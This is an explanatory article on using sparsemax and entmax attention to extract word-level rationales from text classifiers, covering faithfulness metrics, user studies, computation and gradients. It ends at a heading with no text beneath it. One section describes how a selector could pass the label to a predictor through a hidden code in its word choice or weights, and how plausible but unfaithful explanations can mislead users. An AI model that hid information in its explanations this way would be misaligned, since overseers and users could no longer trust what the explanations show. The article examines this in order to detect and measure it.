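# Sparse attention for extracting rationales, and why it does not control their length or contiguity

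## What a rationale is and what is asked of it

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "true" or "false" to a claim. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and users can learn almost nothing from their internal numbers about why a particular text received its label. Rationale extraction gives users an explanation of the model's decision along with the label. This explanation, called the rationale, consists only of words from the input text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, classifies such selections as "highlight explanations" and distinguishes them from free-text explanations and from the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before an answer.

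A sparse attention function can extract a rationale by giving many words in the text a weight of exactly zero and keeping the rest. Guerreiro and Martins (2021) point out in *SPECTRA* that such models avoid the sampling that makes many competing methods hard to train, but lack a direct way to control how many words they select and whether those words are contiguous. How much this matters depends on what people need from a rationale.

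Suppose a classifier labels the review "The acting was not good and the plot dragged" as negative. A sensible rationale would be "not good" and "dragged", since a person who saw only those three words would guess the same label. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) worked with beer reviews that have separate ratings for look and smell. They argued that if the model predicts five stars for look, it should also pick out the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as its reason.

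### From scores to selected words

The classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through an encoder, the part of the network that processes the text in order or all at once. At each position, the encoder computes a hidden state, a vector that represents the word there and some of its surroundings. In the recurrent networks that Lei and colleagues describe, each hidden state depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, so the vector at "good" can contain the information that "not" came just before it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that the hidden state at one position may encode information from any or all of the other words.

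The model then gives each position a score, a single number that may be positive or negative, and converts the scores into attention weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1 over the text. The usual conversion is softmax:

a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Here s_i is the score at position i, a_i is the attention weight there, and n is the number of words. The model multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight and predicts the label from the sum.

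If the nine words of the review have the scores 0, 1, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 3, softmax gives "not" and "dragged" a weight of 0.35 each, "good" 0.13, "acting" and "plot" about 0.05 each, and the other four words just under 0.02 each. Softmax can never give a word zero weight, because the exponential of any number is positive, so if the rationale is every word with a nonzero weight, it is the whole review.

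The common remedy is to keep the k words with the largest weights. With k = 2 the rationale is "not" and "dragged", which a reader could mistake for mild praise. With k = 3 it gains "good" and makes sense again, and with k = 5 it also includes "acting" and "plot". Softmax does not determine k, so k has to be chosen outside the model. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the supporting words, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They acknowledged that continuous values require the evaluator to make some such choice. Jain and colleagues rounded the human average to the nearest ten percent of the text and used 20 percent where no human markings existed. An attention function that produces exact zeros, such as sparsemax, does not need k.

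### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any rationale, however the model produces it, can be judged on two separate criteria, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans.

The nine-word review shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that reviews mentioning the plot are mostly negative in the training data, and the classifier has learned to base its prediction on the word "plot" alone. An explanation that highlights "not good" would then be plausible but unfaithful. Most readers would find it odd to highlight "plot" instead, but that explanation would be faithful and would help someone discover what the classifier had learned.

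Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their own decisions improve. The explanations have what Sun calls utility, meaning that they help users reach a goal, yet they misrepresent the model's reasoning every time. In another of their examples, a judge consults a model's prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will fail to match the model's reasoning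 on some input.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers test for faithfulness indirectly, mostly by deleting words and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, m(r) the probability of that label when the model sees only the rationale r, and m(x without r) the probability when it sees everything else. Then:

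sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text does. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because little evidence remains outside it. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the whole review, 0.85 on "not good" and "dragged" alone, and 0.40 on the other six words. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.50. If the rationale were only "dragged", that word might still yield 0.80 by itself, but the rest of the review might yield 0.75. Sufficiency would still be fairly good at 0.10, but comprehensiveness would fall to 0.15 because "not good" is outside the rationale.

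Comprehensiveness also guards against rationales that reveal the label without explaining it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a system in which one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The selecting part could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predicting part could then infer the label without error from which of the two words it received. This selection is short and perfectly sufficient, but a comprehensiveness test would detect the problem because the real evidence remains in the unselected words.

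A weakness of both measures is that they run the model on texts with words removed. Neural networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those they were trained on, as Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) note in a related setting in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. Part of any drop in probability may therefore occur because the shortened text is unusual, not because it lacks evidence.

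Even so, in experiments by DeYoung and colleagues, attention was better at finding the words people would choose than the words the model needed. They ranked words by ordinary attention weights, by gradients (how strongly a small change to a word's vector would change the prediction) and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed best with the words people had marked in five of the seven datasets, but it was less comprehensive than both alternatives in all seven. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention scored 0.036 for comprehensiveness, against 0.213 for LIME and 0.029 for a random ordering of the words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) also found that people's rationales do not necessarily perform well on automatic measures of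 this kind.

### Why rationales should be short and unbroken

The whole text passes both tests, because its sufficiency is exactly zero, the ideal value, and no evidence remains outside it. But it is useless as an explanation, so Guerreiro and Martins hold that any method of this type needs either a length limit or a component that favours selecting few words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* states this requirement explicitly as a third condition, compactness, which caps both the number of selected words and the number of switches between selected and unselected text.

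Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable, and much later work aimed for the shortest rationale that still supports the prediction. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption. They built a model that extracts rationales of any chosen length and showed its selections from 100 film reviews to 110 crowd workers, hiding all other words. The workers guessed the sentiment of the full review. For comparison, other workers saw random selections of the same length.

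At 10 percent of the text, the extracted words were no better than random ones, with accuracies of 0.61 and 0.63 respectively. At greater lengths, the extracted words gave higher accuracy than random ones, and accuracy began to level off only at around 40 percent of the text. Most earlier studies had used 10 to 30 percent on the same reviews. The result comes from one dataset and one extraction model, so the 40 percent figure may not apply elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that shorter is always better. Users therefore have good reason to want a way to set the length to suit the task and the reader.

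A rationale is contiguous if it forms one or a few unbroken spans. The argument for contiguity is that a word's meaning often depends on its neighbours, as with "good" after "not", an example from Brinner and Zarrieß. They add that context matters even where no "not" occurs, because a reader has to see the neighbouring words to confirm that nothing reverses the meaning.

The main evidence that readers benefit from contiguous rationales comes from a user study by Jain and colleagues. They took 100 film reviews and 100 texts from MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is true. From each text they extracted the best single span of a fixed length, and the same number of top-ranked words regardless of position. They did this with random selection, the earlier model of Lei and colleagues, and their own model, FRESH. Three annotators per rationale guessed the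 text's label and rated how easy the rationale was to read, from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Source of the words | Readability, one span | Readability, separate words | Accuracy, one span | Accuracy, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random | 3.80 | 2.07 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Film reviews | Earlier model | 4.17 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | FRESH | 3.88 | 3.63 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
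| MultiRC | Random | 3.49 | 2.39 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MultiRC | Earlier model | 3.63 | 2.19 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MultiRC | FRESH | 3.68 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Annotators rated single spans easier to read in all six comparisons, usually by more than a full point, and reported more confidence in their guesses. Their guesses were also more accurate in five of the six, all except the earlier model on MultiRC, where separate words led to more correct answers. For these two datasets, the benefit to readability is well supported, and the benefit to understanding somewhat less so.

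Readability does not measure faithfulness, though. Annotators gave a random span from a film review 3.80 for readability, almost the same as the 3.82 they gave to rationales marked by people. Contiguity can also slightly reduce accuracy. The classifiers that Jain and colleagues trained on extracted text did slightly better overall with separate top-ranked words than with single spans. But spans may have a further advantage in explanations that link two parts of an input, such as a claim and its evidence. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) cites an earlier finding that people consider linked spans more plausible than linked single words.

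### Wrappers, filters and embedded methods

Methods for finding rationales differ in how closely they tie the selection of words to the prediction. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) classifies them using a scheme from feature selection, the older problem of choosing a statistical model's input variables. The scheme, set out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003), divides methods into wrappers, filters and embedded methods.

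A wrapper, such as LIME, treats the model as a black box and queries it repeatedly. For the nine-word review, a wrapper could delete each word in turn, run the classifier nine more times, and keep the words whose deletion changes the prediction most.

A filter ranks the words by some measure of importance and keeps the top ones. In Guyon and Elisseeff's usage, a filter runs before training and does not depend on the predictor. Treviso and Martins extend the term to rankings that come from the trained classifier itself, for instance from its gradients. They also count top-k softmax attention as a filter, although the attention weights are part of the model. The classifier computes its prediction from all the words, and the top k are selected afterwards.

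An embedded method selects words as part of computing the prediction. The classical counterpart is a linear model trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients. The penalty drives many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those variables for every input. An embedded explanation method instead selects words separately for each text, so it may select "plot" in one review but not in the next. Rationalizers are embedded methods in which one part of the model selects words and another predicts from those words only. Many of them sample their selections at random during training.

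Treviso and Martins place sparse attention in this group too. The zeros arise before the prediction and help determine it, because a position with zero weight contributes nothing to the weighted sum. In their view, this favours faithfulness because the mechanism that explains the decision can also influence it. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept this claim only after testing. Researchers also regarded ordinary attention as interpretable by design until experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

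## Computing sparsemax weights and reading off the selected words

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced the exponential in softmax with a geometric rule that can return exact zeros. Write z for the list of scores (s_1, …, s_n) and a for a list of attention weights. Sparsemax returns the weights that lie closest to the scores:

sparsemax(z) = the list a in the simplex that minimises (a_1 − s_1)² + … + (a_n − s_n)²

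This is the Euclidean projection of z onto the simplex. With three words, the simplex is a triangle. At each corner one word has all the weight, and along each edge one word has zero weight. The scores are a point in the space around the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is often on an edge or at a corner. Softmax always gives a point strictly inside the triangle, however far apart the scores are.

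### From scores to a threshold

The nearest point has a simple form:

a_i = max(s_i − τ, 0)

The same threshold τ comes off every score, and anything that would fall below zero becomes zero. Only one value of τ makes the weights sum to 1, and four steps find it:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and call them s_(1), s_(2), and so on.
2. Find the support size k, the largest k for which 1 + k·s_(k) is greater than s_(1) + … + s_(k).
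3. Compute τ = (s_(1) + … + s_(k) − 1) / k.
4. Subtract τ from every score and set negative results to zero.

The condition in step 2 holds if the k-th word would still have a positive weight when the k highest-scoring words share all the weight. For example, four words could have the scores z = (1.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5), which are already in descending order.

| k | 1 + k·s_(k) | Sum of the k highest scores | Condition |
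|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | holds |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | holds |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | fails |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.9 | fails |

The support size is therefore 2 and the threshold is (2.1 − 1) / 2 = 0.55. Subtracting the threshold from the scores gives 0.65, 0.35, −0.25 and −1.05, and setting the negative results to zero gives the weights (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Including the third word in the support would lower the threshold to 0.47 and give that word a weight of −0.17, but weights on the simplex cannot be negative. Softmax turns the same scores into weights of about (0.43, 0.32, 0.17, 0.08). The squared distance from the scores is 1.28 for the softmax weights and 0.95 for the sparsemax weights.

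### From weights to a rationale

Treviso and Martins take every word with a nonzero weight as the explanation, which in the four-word example means the first two words.

Sparsemax never gives a lower-scoring word more weight than a higher-scoring one, so the support always consists of the k highest-scoring words, with tied words either all included or all excluded. The top-k rule for softmax also selects the highest-scoring words, but with sparsemax k depends on the scores and can change from text to text. Word order does not affect the weights, so swapping the scores of two words only swaps their weights, unless an extra term links the weights of neighbouring words, as in the variant fusedmax.

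In the nine-word film review, "not" and "dragged" have the highest scores, 3 each, followed by "good" with 2. Step 2 fails at k = 3, since 1 + 3·2 = 7 is less than 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the threshold is 2.5. "Not" and "dragged" get weights of 0.5 each, and "good" gets 0. Sparsemax doesn't require choosing k in advance, but here it selects the same misleading pair of words as the top two softmax weights.

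Exact zeros also make the weights less sensitive to irrelevant text. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved that adding a word with a low enough score does not change the other sparsemax weights, while under softmax every added word lowers all the other weights. If the four-word text gains a fifth word with a score of 0.5, just under the threshold, sparsemax still gives (0.65, 0.35) to the first two words, but softmax cuts the first word's weight from 0.43 to 0.35.

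### Gradients

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For this it needs the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of every weight with respect to every score. For sparsemax with support size k, the entries are:

∂a_i/∂s_j = 1 − 1/k if i = j and word i is in the support

∂a_i/∂s_j = −1/k if i and j are different words and both are in the support

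∂a_i/∂s_j = 0 in all other cases

In the four-word example, k = 2, so raising the first score by 0.01 raises the first weight by 0.005 and lowers the second by the same amount. A small change to the third or fourth score changes no weight. Under softmax, raising the third score by 0.01 would raise its weight by about 0.0014 and lower the other three slightly.

These derivatives are exact. A rationalizer that samples a yes-or-no choice for each word, such as Lei and colleagues', cannot differentiate through the choice, so it must estimate the gradient from random samples. Sparsemax involves no randomness, and its weights change continuously with the scores. The derivative is undefined only at the points where a word enters or leaves the support, and Martins and Astudillo note that training can use any of the limiting values there.

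Because of the zeros in the Jacobian, training can leave a word's score unchanged even when more weight on that word would reduce the loss. Let v_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight a_i. Backpropagation, the procedure that passes derivatives back through the network, gives each supported word's score the gradient v_i minus the average of v over the support, and gives every other score zero. Suppose the support is the first two words and v = (0.4, −0.2, −1.0, 0.3). More weight on the third word would reduce the loss faster than more weight on any other word. The average of v over the support is 0.1, so the scores receive the gradients (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0). Training shifts weight from the first word to the second and leaves the third word's score unchanged. With softmax, the third score's gradient would have been about −0.17, so training would have raised that score.

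A word outside the support therefore gets no gradient through the attention weights on that example, even when the model would do better by using it. Updates from the selected words or from other texts can still raise its score above the threshold later, because the same parameters produce the scores for all words and texts.

Because of these zeros, the backward step takes time proportional to the number of selected words once the support is known, whereas the backward step for softmax has to go through the whole text.

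### Entmax and the role of alpha

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, entmax, with a parameter α:

α-entmax(z) = the list a in the simplex that maximises a_1·s_1 + … + a_n·s_n + H_α(a)

H_α(a) = [(a_1 − a_1^α) + … + (a_n − a_n^α)] / (α(α − 1))

The sum of the products of weights and scores is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring word. The entropy H_α measures how evenly the weight is spread, so adding it favours spreading the weight over more words. As α approaches 1, H_α becomes Shannon entropy and the solution is softmax. At α = 2, H_α equals half the difference between 1 and the sum of squared weights, so maximising the whole expression is the same as minimising the squared distance between the weights and the scores, which is the definition of sparsemax.

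For every α above 1, the solution again has a threshold:

a_i = max((α − 1)·s_i − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

The parameter α affects how far a word's score can fall below the highest score before the word gets zero weight. With two words, the lower-scoring one gets zero once it trails by 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for α = 1.5. This gap grows without limit as α approaches 1, so softmax never gives a word zero weight. In longer texts, a word that trails the highest score by this much always gets zero, but it can get zero at a smaller gap if other words take up the weight, as the third word in the four-word example does at 0.9. Because the weights depend only on the gaps between scores, adding a constant to all scores has no effect, but multiplying them by a constant can change which words are selected.

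Peters and colleagues found an exact procedure for α = 1.5, often called 1.5-entmax. It halves the scores and sorts them. For the k highest halved scores, it computes the mean M and the sum S of squared deviations from M, then sets τ = M − √((1 − S)/k). The correct k is the one for which τ lies between the k-th halved score and the next one. In the four-word example, k = 3, M = 0.4, S = 0.105 and τ = −0.146. Subtracting τ from each halved score and squaring the positive differences gives the weights below.

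| Function | Weights for the four scores | Words selected from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.429, 0.318, 0.174, 0.078 | all nine |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.557, 0.355, 0.088, 0 | "not" (0.48), "good" (0.04), "dragged" (0.48) |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | "not" (0.50), "dragged" (0.50) |

On the review, 1.5-entmax happens to recover the sensible rationale, because the score for "good" is 1 below the highest and the cut-off is now 2. The scores are only illustrative, so this result doesn't show that α = 1.5 is better in general, but it does show that, with the same scores, a word can be in the rationale under one value of α and not under another. "Good" also counts as selected with a weight of only 0.04, just as words with twelve times that weight do.

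In trained models the difference in sparsity is moderate. Peters and colleagues counted the source words with nonzero weight each time a German-to-English translation model produced a word. The average was 24.25 with softmax, 5.55 with 1.5-entmax and 3.75 with sparsemax. A classifier that judges a whole text may select quite different numbers of words, because in translation only a few source words matter for each translated word.

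The choice of α also affects training. The Jacobian of sparsemax (α = 2) depends only on which words are in the support, so it is identical for the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). For other values of α, it also depends on the size of the weights. With 1.5-entmax, a word's influence on the gradient shrinks smoothly as its weight approaches zero, while with sparsemax it stops abruptly at the threshold. Peters and colleagues suggest that gradients for α other than 2 may be more informative for this reason. Words with zero weight get no gradient in either case.

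### The first experiment with sparse attention

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One recurrent network read the premise and another read the hypothesis. The model then scored each premise word by comparing its hidden state with the final hidden state of the hypothesis, and took a weighted sum over the premise words. They compared versions with no attention, softmax attention, sparsemax attention and logistic attention, which gives each word its own value between 0 and 1 without making the values sum to 1.

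| Attention | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Logistic | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax scored 0.12 points higher than softmax on the test set and 0.34 points lower on the development set, and Martins and Astudillo describe the two as similar. The result matters mainly because it shows that a model can leave most premise words out of its weighted sum without losing accuracy.

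The sparsemax paper gave much less evidence for its claim about interpretability. It showed four sentence pairs, all taken from an earlier paper on attention and all classified correctly, and marked the premise words with nonzero weight. For a premise about a boy on a camel and the hypothesis that a boy is riding an animal, the model selected "rides on" and "camel". When the premise described a girl in a pink coat and the hypothesis gave her a blue jacket, it selected "a pink coat" but also "yellow", the colour of her toy golf club. In the longest example, the hypothesis was that two mimes sit in complete silence. The word "laughs" is enough to contradict this, but the model also selected "seated next", "man" and "clasping".

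Martins and Astudillo concluded from these examples that sparsemax gives a more compact and more interpretable selection than softmax. The examples clearly show compactness, but they did not test interpretability with human readers or a deletion test, or compare the selections with the highest softmax weights on the same sentences. All four predictions were correct, so the examples don't show what the selections look like when the model is wrong. The network for the hypothesis also started from the last hidden state of the premise, so information about any premise word could reach the prediction without passing through the attention weights. The selected words may therefore not fully explain the prediction. The version without attention had only this route and still came within about 1.2 points of sparsemax.

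The finding on accuracy has held up better. Treviso and Martins later trained recurrent classifiers with all three functions on four text classification datasets and on SNLI.

| Dataset | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 86.16 | 86.11 | 86.27 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.79 | 91.72 | 91.52 |
| AgNews (news topics) | 96.28 | 96.30 | 96.37 |
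| Yelp (business reviews) | 75.80 | 75.72 | 75.72 |
| SNLI | 78.34 | 79.20 | 78.78 |

On the four classification tasks the functions differ by less than 0.3 points, and on SNLI both sparse versions score slightly higher. A classifier of this kind can therefore use exact zeros with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Computing cost and current software

Sorting n scores takes time proportional to n log n, and more elaborate methods need only linear time. For a classifier that computes one list of weights over a few hundred words, this step is a small part of the total computation. It becomes a serious burden in transformers, the networks behind current language models, where every word has its own list of weights over the other words. For a text of 8,000 words, each layer computes 8,000 such lists many times over. Martins and Astudillo warned in 2016 that sorting is less suited to graphics processors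 (GPUs) than softmax is.

Early implementations were slower than softmax but usable. In 2019, Peters and colleagues trained their translation models at about 14,500 words per second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact method for α = 1.5, and 10,500 with bisection, which works for any α above 1. Bisection skips the sort and searches for τ directly. In the four-word example, τ must lie between 0.2 and 0.95. The midpoint, 0.575, gives weights that sum to 0.95 instead of 1, so the search continues in the lower half. Each step halves the range. A better method also uses the slope. Two words are above 0.575, so the sum rises by 2 for each unit that τ falls, and τ must fall by 0.025 to add the missing 0.05. This gives the exact answer, 0.55, in one step.

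*AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) combined bisection with a method of this faster type that uses curvature as well as slope. On lists of 8,192 scores, the combined method took 2.38 milliseconds, while standard bisection took 36.67. When a small GPT-2 language model was trained with 1.5-entmax attention, each training step took 1.03 seconds with the combined method, 3.61 with sorting and 7.78 with bisection. A step with an optimised softmax instead of 1.5-entmax took 0.98 seconds.

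*AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) presents the fastest version as of 2026. It estimates τ by counting how many scores fall into each of a few bins, then usually needs only one or two more steps to find τ. It also skips blocks of the weight matrix that contain only zeros. When more than about 60 percent of the blocks are empty, training is at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2, a heavily optimised implementation of softmax attention. The gain is limited to training so far because there is no fully optimised version for running finished models. *DashAttention* (2026) uses the same solver in a newer attention method for long texts.

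Sorting is also still used. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a single GPU program that sorts, sums and thresholds lists of hundreds to a few thousand numbers in one pass. The paper applies it to a matching problem rather than attention, but most texts that people classify have lengths in the same range.

Anyone building a rationale extractor can use existing functions. The entmax package for PyTorch, available on GitHub, has exact versions of sparsemax and 1.5-entmax and a bisection version for other values of α. It also computes gradients with respect to α, so a model can learn α during training. Posit's documentation lists sparsemax as a built-in function of the neural network library Keras 3. The *AdaSplash* package on PyPI has GPU functions for sparsemax and 1.5-entmax that use the new solver. Its newest full attention program supports only α = 1.5 in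 models that process text from left to right, so transformer classifiers that process text in both directions, or that use sparsemax in every layer, fall back on the 2025 version.

For rationales, exactness matters more than speed. An approximate τ that is slightly too low leaves a tiny weight on a word that should have none. The prediction hardly changes, but the word now counts as selected. Each text has only one list of weights, so the exact sorting method is fast enough to use.

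## Choosing where the weights act, and what a zero then rules out

A zero weight cancels whatever it multiplies, which is a hidden state in some models and an input word in others. Researchers call both designs sparse attention. Guerreiro and Martins attribute masking the input words with sparsemax weights to Treviso and Martins, whose own classifiers average hidden states. The two designs are easy to confuse, but they differ in whether a word outside the rationale can still change the prediction.

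### Averaging hidden states

Treviso and Martins' text classifiers encode, score and average in the usual order, but use sparsemax or 1.5-entmax instead of softmax. Their recurrent encoder processes the text in both directions before any selection, so every hidden state can contain information about any word in the text.

Take the review "The food was not good", and suppose for simplicity that each hidden state is a single number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. The encoder gives "good" a value of 2 after most words and −2 after "not". If sparsemax puts all the weight on "good", the weighted sum is −2, which a standard logistic output turns into a probability of 0.12 for "positive". Deleting "not" reverses the prediction, because the sum becomes 2 and the probability 0.88. The rationale is "good" in both cases, and "not" has a weight of exactly zero in the original review.

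The same point holds in general. If one word changes slightly, the weighted sum changes by approximately:

Σ a_i · (change in h_i) + Σ (change in a_i) · h_i

Here a_i is the weight and h_i the hidden state at position i. A zero weight for word j removes only the i = j term of the first sum. Its other terms remain because word j can affect the hidden states at other positions. The second sum remains because the scores come from the hidden states, so "not" can also raise or lower the score of "good".

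In this design, a zero means only that the hidden state at that position does not enter the sum. The support is a list of positions, and the words at those positions may be a poor guide to the information stored there. In an extreme case, the encoder could store the sentiment of a whole review in the hidden state at the final full stop, and the rationale would consist of only that full stop. Only measurement can establish how much trained encoders mix information between words.

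### Masking input words

The sparsemax baseline of Guerreiro and Martins is a rationalizer with two parts, a selector and a predictor, each with its own encoder. It works as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a score.
2. Sparsemax turns the scores into weights.
3. The model multiplies each word's input vector by its weight, so that a word with zero weight becomes a vector of zeros.
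4. The predictor reads the masked vectors and predicts the label.

With x_i for the input vector of word i and z_i for its weight, the prediction is:

predictor(z_1·x_1, …, z_n·x_n)

If the selector puts all the weight on "good" in the example, the predictor receives four vectors of zeros and the vector for "good". That vector comes from a fixed dictionary and is the same in every review, so it holds no information about "not". A predictor that treats "good" as praise will get this review wrong. If the selector instead gives "not" and "good" a weight of 0.5 each, the predictor's encoder can combine them and get the review right. Training therefore favours selectors that include the negation, although "not" gets no gradient through the weights on an example where its weight is zero.

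A zero weight rules out more under masking than under averaging. If the weights stay the same, replacing the zero-weight word "not" with any other word would not change the prediction. The sufficiency test from the *ERASER* benchmark is therefore uninformative if the tester keeps the original weights, because the predictor receives the same input as before and the sufficiency score is always zero. The test can be informative only if the selector runs again on the shortened text.

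Some models for sentence pairs fall between masking and averaging. Guerreiro and Martins also built models that link words in a premise to words in a hypothesis, using a constrained selection layer in place of sparsemax. In the ordinary version, the predictor receives the links and the hidden states of all premise words. In a version they call faithful, the predictor receives information about the premise only through the links.

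The extra route mattered more when the selection was tighter. On SNLI, closing it lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.86 to 0.85 when each premise word could have at most one link, but from 0.85 to 0.82 when the model could keep at most four links. On MNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, closing it lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.68 for a model with at most six links. However, even the faithful version links hidden states instead of input words, so a "not" without any link can still affect the prediction through the hidden state of a linked neighbour, as it can in the averaging design.

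### What the selection itself can carry

Masking blocks the direct route from an unselected word to the predictor, but the word can still affect the prediction through the selector. The selector processes the whole text, including "not", so its weights can depend on every word. It could therefore compute the label itself and pass it to the predictor as a code. The table shows two possible codes for a pair of reviews, with the weights in brackets.

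| Code | "The food was good" | "The food was not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | "good" (1.0) | "food" (1.0) |
| Size of weights | "food" (0.1), "good" (0.9) | "food" (0.9), "good" (0.1) |

A predictor can learn either code and label both reviews correctly without receiving "not". The word-choice code works like the first-word, last-word trick from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, but it is harder to notice here because "food" and "good" both look relevant to a restaurant review. With the weight code, a user who sees only the selected words gets the same rationale for two opposite predictions.

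The weights sum to 1, so two equally weighted words each reach the predictor at half strength, and twenty at one-twentieth. The size of the vectors therefore reveals how many words the selector chose, even if no code based on size has developed. Rounding every nonzero weight up to 1 after training would remove such a code, though the predictor might then perform worse because it had learned from scaled vectors. Rounding would not change which words are selected or their positions, which the predictor can still use because the masked words stay in place as vectors of zeros.

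Very small weights can also matter, because a later part of the network may amplify them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes this happening with an activation function called SoLU. Its designers wanted a few neurons in each layer to dominate, each standing for one recognisable concept. SoLU did shrink the values of the other neurons, but these still held a mixture of many concepts, and a later normalisation step could scale them up again. The example concerns neurons, not words, but a predictor could amplify a word with a weight of 0.01 in the same way.

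Accuracy cannot show whether a trained selector uses a code. On IMDB film reviews, the sparsemax baseline of Guerreiro and Martins selected 2 percent of the words on average, or about five or six in a typical review. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, against 0.90 for a model that read the full text. Those few words may be enough to determine a review's sentiment, but a selector that computed the sentiment from the full text and used five words to signal it would achieve the same score.

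Treviso and Martins ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring the problem. They trained two models together to explain an already trained classifier. An explainer selected words from the text with sparsemax, and a simple machine reader predicted the classifier's decision from those words. Because the two models might develop a trivial code, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from using 127 common words such as "the" and hid the classifier's decision from it most of the time. By the end of training, the explainer received the decision with a probability of 20 percent.

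They then showed people the selected words, in shuffled order, for 200 film reviews and 200 SNLI sentence pairs. For SNLI, both the people and the machine reader also had the full hypothesis. The explainer selected fewer than three words per text on average.

| Dataset | Decisions recovered by the machine reader (%) | Decisions recovered by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 98.5 | 96.75 |
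| SNLI | 93.5 | 58.0 |

On film reviews, people did almost as well as the machine reader, which suggests that the words made sense to them and were not a hidden code. But it does not show that these words drove the classifier's decision, because an explainer that has already identified a review as negative can pick any word that sounds negative.

On SNLI the gap was 35.5 points. The machine reader could evidently extract information from the selected words that people could not. Part of the gap has an ordinary explanation, since the machine reader had trained on many such selections and could learn statistical regularities of the dataset. In a related test, a machine reader with no premise words still matched about 74 percent of the classifier's decisions. The hypothesis alone therefore leaves almost 20 points unexplained. When the words came from a classifier with ordinary sparsemax attention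 and no joint training, the gap was only 9.75 points, with 82 percent for the machine reader and 72.25 percent for people.

The explainer was a separate model, so these figures do not measure leakage in the masking design of Guerreiro and Martins. The training pressure is similar, though, because in both cases one part reads everything and another must succeed with the selected words. The masking baseline also lacks the precautions that Treviso and Martins took. Their experiment is good evidence that word choice can carry information that people cannot read, but it does not isolate the effect of the weight sizes.

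Even without a code, we can know which words the predictor received and still not know how it used them. Guerreiro and Martins tested one of their linking models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge by shared words. A pair might be "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge", which have the same words, though the second does not follow from the first. The model was right on only 0.5 percent of such pairs, and on 99.98 percent after training with 30,000 additional examples of this type.

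The links between words nevertheless looked similar before and after the additional training. Guerreiro and Martins concluded from inspecting examples, without measuring the similarity, that the training had changed how the model used the links. A user who compared only the rationales could have missed an almost complete reversal in the model's behaviour.

### Many heads and many layers

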